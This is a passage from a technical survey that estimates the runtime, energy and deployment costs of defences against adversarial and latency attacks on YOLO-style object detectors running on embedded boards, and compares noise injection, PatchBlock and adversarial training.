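Generating the numbers also takes time. At about 50 simple operations per Gaussian value, the array needs 164 million operations, which take 0.4 milliseconds on a graphics processor that performs 400 billion per second. With the least efficient arrangement, one noise layer therefore takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The graphics processor must generate the noise because the main processor would be far too slow.

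Adding noise to the image involves three eighths as many values as adding it to the first layer's output, and takes about 0.35 milliseconds. The outputs of all the convolutional layers in YOLOv5s total about 24 million values, seven times as many as the first layer's, so adding noise to every layer takes about 6.7 milliseconds.

### The budget

In the next table, two-pass detection compares a pass on the image without added noise to a pass with it, and ten-pass voting uses ten passes with added noise. The fusion times are guesses of 0.5 milliseconds for two lists of boxes and 1 millisecond for ten.

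| Defence | Total noise time | Frame time | Frames per second | Energy per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 16.4 ms | 61 | 0.25 J |
| Noise on the image | 0.35 ms | 16.8 ms | 60 | 0.25 J |
| One noise layer | 0.9 ms | 17.3 ms | 58 | 0.26 J |
| Noise in every layer | 6.7 ms | 23.1 ms | 43 | 0.35 J |
| Two-pass detection | 0.35 ms | 33.7 ms | 30 | 0.50 J |
| Ten-pass voting | 3.5 ms | 168.5 ms | 6 | 2.5 J |

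A single noise layer would add little time even if it took three times as long as estimated, and the detector would still run at 52 fps. With noise in every layer, the same error would reduce the speed to 27 fps, too slow for a 30 fps camera. Even if adding noise took no time, ten-pass voting would save only 3.5 of its 168.5 milliseconds.

Two-pass detection takes almost exactly as long as a 30 fps camera allows per frame, and a complete application would probably take longer. When Chen and colleagues ran YOLOv5s in a processing pipeline, the average time per image rose from 16.4 to 23 milliseconds. A second pass would bring that to about 40 milliseconds, or 25 fps.

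Processing the noisy copies as one batch, as PixelDP does, can shorten the total time. But ten copies would fit into 33 milliseconds only if each took about a fifth as long as it does alone, which is unlikely on a small board.

The energy figures cover only the time when the detector is running. At 30 fps, the undefended board would be idle for about half of each frame interval. If it drew 5 watts while idle, it would use 0.33 joules per frame instead of 0.25, and two-pass detection would use about 50% more energy than undefended detection instead of twice as much. With ten-pass voting, the board would draw the full 15 watts continuously and still skip four of every five frames.

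### Random operations that disappear

The budget applies only if the noise layer is still in the network after the move from the training software to the board. Developers usually export a trained network to ONNX, a common file format, and a vendor's converter then translates the file for a particular chip. Converters are designed for networks that always give the same output for the same input, and they handle randomness as a leftover from training.

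Qualcomm's *Supported ONNX Ops*, in the August 2026 version, lists dropout, which sets random activations to zero, as supported only in test mode, where it does nothing. TensorRT has the same restriction and does not support the ONNX operations that draw random yes-or-no values or random categories. A defence that drops activations at random could therefore convert without an error and run with no randomness. The developer might not notice, because accuracy on clean images would stay the same or improve.

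TensorRT can generate Gaussian noise, but the only random operation on Qualcomm's list of supported operations is uniform. The list also includes logarithms, square roots, cosines and multiplication, so developers could use the Box–Muller method to turn uniform numbers into Gaussian noise. They could also replace dropout by comparing uniform numbers with a threshold. Each workaround adds operations that read and write the whole array, unless the compiler merges them.

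A compiler may merge a convolution with the activation function that follows it. This merging, called fusion, normally saves time because the intermediate values never go out to memory. A noise layer between the two can prevent fusion, which adds another 13.1 MB of memory traffic for the array above, or about 0.26 milliseconds. A compiler that computes the constant parts of a network in advance can cause a worse problem. It could treat noise that doesn't depend on the image as constant and replace it with a single stored draw, so that every frame receives the same noise.

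Vendors also treat seeds differently. According to ONNX's *RandomUniform*, software should generate a seed if the model file contains none. TensorRT ignores any seed in the file. Huawei's *RandomNormal*, which describes Gaussian noise on the company's AI chips, gives a default seed of 0. A model without a seed could therefore produce unpredictable noise on one board and the same noise after every restart on another.

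A simple test catches most of these failures. Two runs on the same image should give slightly different outputs, even if the device is restarted before each run. The spread of the outputs should also match the spread in the training software, because the converter may have kept the noise but changed its strength.

### Accelerators without a random-number operation

Many boards have a separate accelerator that runs common network layers using less power than the graphics processor. NVIDIA's is called the deep learning accelerator (DLA). *DLA Supported Layers and Restrictions* lists convolution, pooling, basic arithmetic and a few other operations, but nothing that generates random numbers.

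If a network contains a layer that the DLA doesn't support, TensorRT can split the network and run that layer on the graphics processor. The array then has to pass to that processor and back. NVIDIA's *GPU Fallback Mode* notes that TensorRT may also insert layers that rearrange the data into the format the DLA requires. If each rearrangement reads and writes the whole array once, two of them add about 0.5 milliseconds to the noise layer's 0.9.

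One split is tolerable, but adding noise in every layer would split YOLOv5s into dozens of separately compiled pieces. A DLA core can hold only 16 of these at a time, so this defence probably could not run on the DLA in that form.

The DLA can add two arrays of the same shape, so the developer can give the network a second input, fill it with fresh noise generated elsewhere, and let the DLA do the addition. The network then contains no random operation for a converter to reject or remove. Noise stored inside the model would be the same for every frame, which would defeat the purpose. It would also take up 13.1 MB for this one array, because the DLA on Orin chips uses four bytes for each such constant.

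Adding noise to the image avoids nearly all of these difficulties, because the program does it before calling the network. Random resizing and padding works the same way, as long as the padded image is always the same size, because the DLA does not accept inputs that change size between frames.

### Small noise in 8-bit arithmetic

Embedded accelerators are often fastest with 8-bit integers, which can represent only 256 different values. A scale factor sets the step Δ between neighbouring values. If an activation already lies on one of the steps, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes it only when the noise exceeds half a step. The probability is

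P(change) = 2Φ(−Δ/2σ)

| Noise σ, in steps | Values that change |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 62% |

If a layer's activations range from −12.7 to 12.7, one step is 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.02 changes 1.2% of the values, or about 41,000 in the array above, each by a full step. At σ = 0.01, only about two of the 3.3 million values change, so the defence has almost no effect. Image noise is much less affected, because σ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 brightness levels.

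Adding the noise before rounding would preserve more of it. Accelerators usually add up products at higher precision and round only the total, so most totals lie between two steps and a little noise can change which step they round to. At σ = 0.2 steps, about 16% of the rounded values would change, compared with 1.2% when the noise is added after rounding. But the rounding normally happens inside the convolution, where a developer cannot insert anything. TensorRT's random operations produce only 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, according to NVIDIA, so a noise layer in an 8-bit network also needs conversions between number formats.

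Running the network at half precision avoids the rounding but gives up some of the speed. On the DLA of NVIDIA's Orin chips, half-precision convolutions can take up to twice as long as on the older Xavier.

Rounding can also make the detector itself less accurate. In *A Hardware-Aware Analysis of PTQ and QAT Quantized CNNs for Object Detection*, Jariri, Allabouche and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find one handwritten digit in a 64 × 64 image. Converting the network to 8 bits without retraining reduced its average overlap (IoU) with the true box from 0.92 to 0.22. Retraining with simulated rounding brought the overlap back to 0.89. The test probably exaggerates the danger of rounding. Even 16-bit numbers, which should be ample for this task, gave an overlap of only 0.34 without retraining, so the number range was probably badly chosen.

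In a simulation of the finished circuit, the retrained 8-bit network reached only 0.28. Giving the layers that predict the box more fractional bits raised this to 0.89, so box positions evidently need finer arithmetic than the rest of this network. A developer who adds noise layers to an 8-bit detector would therefore have to retrain it with both the rounding and the noise, and keep noise out of the last layers.

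### Repeating a result

An engineer investigating a missed pedestrian normally runs the recorded frame through the detector again. With fresh noise, the second run may detect the pedestrian. TensorRT ignores seeds, so the engineer cannot replay the original run exactly if the noise is generated inside the network.

Supplying the noise as an input solves this too. The program can use a new 256-bit seed for every frame and store it next to the image. At 30 fps, the seeds take 83 MB per day. The seeds should be independent, because if the program derived them all from one running generator and stored its state, a stolen log could reveal the noise for future frames as well as past ones.

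Noise injection makes testing slower, because one correct result no longer shows that the detector handles an image reliably. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of noise draws for an image, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. A set of 10,000 images therefore needs almost 3 million runs. At 16.8 milliseconds each, these take about 14 hours, while testing each image once without noise takes less than three minutes. The tester would have to repeat the runs after every change to the model or its software.

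Safety certification may further limit the choice of operations. NVIDIA says that only a restricted subset of TensorRT is certified for DRIVE, its platform for vehicles, so a developer would have to check whether that subset includes the random operations. Adding noise outside the network avoids this question, but the code that generates the noise becomes part of the safety-critical system and needs its own review.

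### Extra boxes and latency attacks

Noise can also slow a detector by creating weak boxes that NMS has to process. Chen and colleagues analysed the time for each stage of NMS. Discarding boxes with low confidence takes time proportional to the number of boxes, and sorting the rest takes slightly more than that. Comparing every pair and deleting the duplicates takes time proportional to the square of the number. For small numbers of boxes, fixed overheads hide this growth. If C boxes reach the comparison stage, the time is roughly

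T ≈ T₀ for C up to a threshold, and T ≈ aC² above it

where T₀ and a depend on the hardware.

Ordinary noise is unlikely to add enough boxes to reach the steep part of this curve. On the clean images in the Jetson test, up to a few hundred boxes reached NMS, with no visible effect on the time. Even an attacked image with 4,098 boxes took only 18.7 milliseconds in total. If noise pushed 1% of the detector's 25,200 candidate boxes over the threshold, the 252 extra boxes would ruin its accuracy without noticeably slowing it down.

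Latency attacks such as *Overload* deliberately produce far more boxes. *Overload* changes the image to raise the confidence of as many candidate boxes as possible, concentrating on areas that still contain few. On YOLOv5s, more than 90% of attacked images produced over 20,000 boxes for NMS, and the median time rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. In the pipeline test, the frame rate fell from 43.5 to 4.3 fps when every image was attacked, and to 12.3 fps when a quarter were. The attacker had full access to the model and could change the whole image. Chen and colleagues leave a printable version to later work.

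A defence that uses up the spare time in each frame makes such an attack easier. By the square rule, the undefended detector can handle roughly 7,000 boxes and still finish within 33 milliseconds. With noise in every layer, the limit falls to about 5,400, and two-pass detection has no time left for extra boxes. These estimates are rough, because attacked images with similar box counts took from 122 to 294 milliseconds.

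Merging passes before NMS can make the problem much worse. If each of ten passes produces 24,000 boxes and runs NMS on them, the frame takes about 2.2 seconds. If the software pools all 240,000 boxes first, it has to compare 100 times as many pairs as in one pass, which would take about 20 seconds. A multi-pass defence should therefore run NMS on each pass before merging the results.

A limit on the number of boxes prevents the worst delays. However, if false boxes have higher confidence than real ones, the limit removes the real ones and the detector misses objects. A limit low enough to be safe could also discard real objects in a crowded scene.

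### PatchBlock: a defence that adds no noise

Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, describe a defence for embedded boards that cleans the image before it reaches the network. It has three stages:

1. It cuts the image into overlapping windows, typically 50 pixels wide.
2. It measures how strongly the pixel values in each window depend on those in neighbouring windows, and picks out the most unusual 1%. Adversarial patches tend to stand out on this measure.
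3. It rebuilds the unusual windows from their strongest components, keeping 85% to 90% of the information, which removes much of the patch's fine structure.

The second stage uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that finds outliers. Building the trees involves random sampling, but a fixed seed would make the result repeatable. PatchBlock requires no retraining or access to the network.

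When YOLOv4 was attacked with a standard patch, the defence raised average precision for people from 14.28% to 92.86% on one data set and from 17.07% to 100% on another. The tests may have been very small, because the first two figures match 2 and 13 out of 14, and 17.07% matches 7 out of 41. The classifier results are more reliable because they come from 1,000 ImageNet images. On a Jetson Orin, the defence raised ResNet-50's accuracy under a patch attack from 3.0% to 68.0%, compared with 79.6% on clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might reduce the protection, but they report no test of a patch designed to look normal to the second stage.

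The defence took 0.78 seconds to process one 416 × 416 image on the main processor of a Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on the smaller Orin Nano. Both times are longer than ten-pass voting takes in the budget above, although the defence is described as lightweight. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.78 seconds. A 640 × 640 image has 2.4 times as many pixels and would presumably take longer.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that PatchBlock preserves throughput because it runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the network. This overlap helps only if both stages take about the same time. In their classification tests on the two boards, PatchBlock took two to four times as long as the network, so the graphics processor would be idle most of the time. They suggest processing two to four images together, which could raise the frame rate if the main processor has idle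 cores, but would not reduce the delay for any single image.

PatchBlock used 15.8 joules per batch, while two other patch defences used 20.6 and 48.9. These figures come from a laptop, so they do not show how much energy PatchBlock would use on a Jetson. Its advantage over image noise is that it works against patches.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds no operations to the network, so a pass takes the same time as before and the output stays repeatable.

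Canady, Zhou and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, timed several adversarially trained detectors on a Jetson TX2, an older board, and found small differences in both directions but no consistent slowdown. The researchers suggest that detectors ran faster on strongly attacked images because they found fewer objects. This fits the way non-maximum suppression (NMS) works, since it takes less time when there are fewer candidate boxes to compare.

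The benefit depended on the network's size. In one version of the training, accuracy on attacked images improved by up to 17 points for the full YOLOv3, but by only one or two for YOLOv3-tiny, the kind of model small boards need. Canady and colleagues think the smaller network has too few weights to benefit from the extra training images.

Adversarial training can also counter latency attacks. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on images that an attack had altered to produce false objects, mainly in the background. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 fps.

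The defence lowers clean accuracy. For YOLOv5s, mAP@0.5 fell from 73.3% to 68.9% on a standard set of photographs, but from 50.7% to 34.6% on driving scenes, which contain many small vehicles and pedestrians. A loss of 16 points is large for a defence whose main advantage is that it adds no run-time overhead, and it occurred even though training used a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

### The defences compared

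The table gives time and energy relative to the undefended detector. The estimates come from the budget above and assume constant power. A dash means there is no suitable figure.

| Defence | Passes | Time | Energy | Retraining | Hardware access | Evidence on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image | 1 | +2% | +2% | Optional | None | Estimated |
| One noise layer | 1 | +6% | +6% | Usually | Compiler must support random operations or a noise input | Estimated |
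| Noise in every layer | 1 | +41% | +41% | Yes | Same as for one layer | Estimated |
| Two-pass detection, noise on the image | 2 | 2.1× | 2.1× | No | None | Estimated |
| HASI on its own accelerator | 2 or more | 1.6–2× | – | No | Custom circuit | Measured on an FPGA |
| Ten-pass voting | 10 | 10× | 10× | Usually | None | Estimated |
| AdROD-I | 10, plus the original detector | 12× | – | Yes, for the network that generates the weights | None | Measured on a Jetson |
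| Undervolting to correct labels | 1 | About the same | About −30% from factory voltage, at most −6% from the lowest safe voltage | Yes | Voltage control | Energy measured, faults simulated |
| PatchBlock | 1 | +0.78 s per image on a Jetson Orin | 15.8 J per batch on a laptop | No | None | Measured |
| Adversarial training | 1 | About the same | About the same | Yes | None | Time measured, energy estimated |
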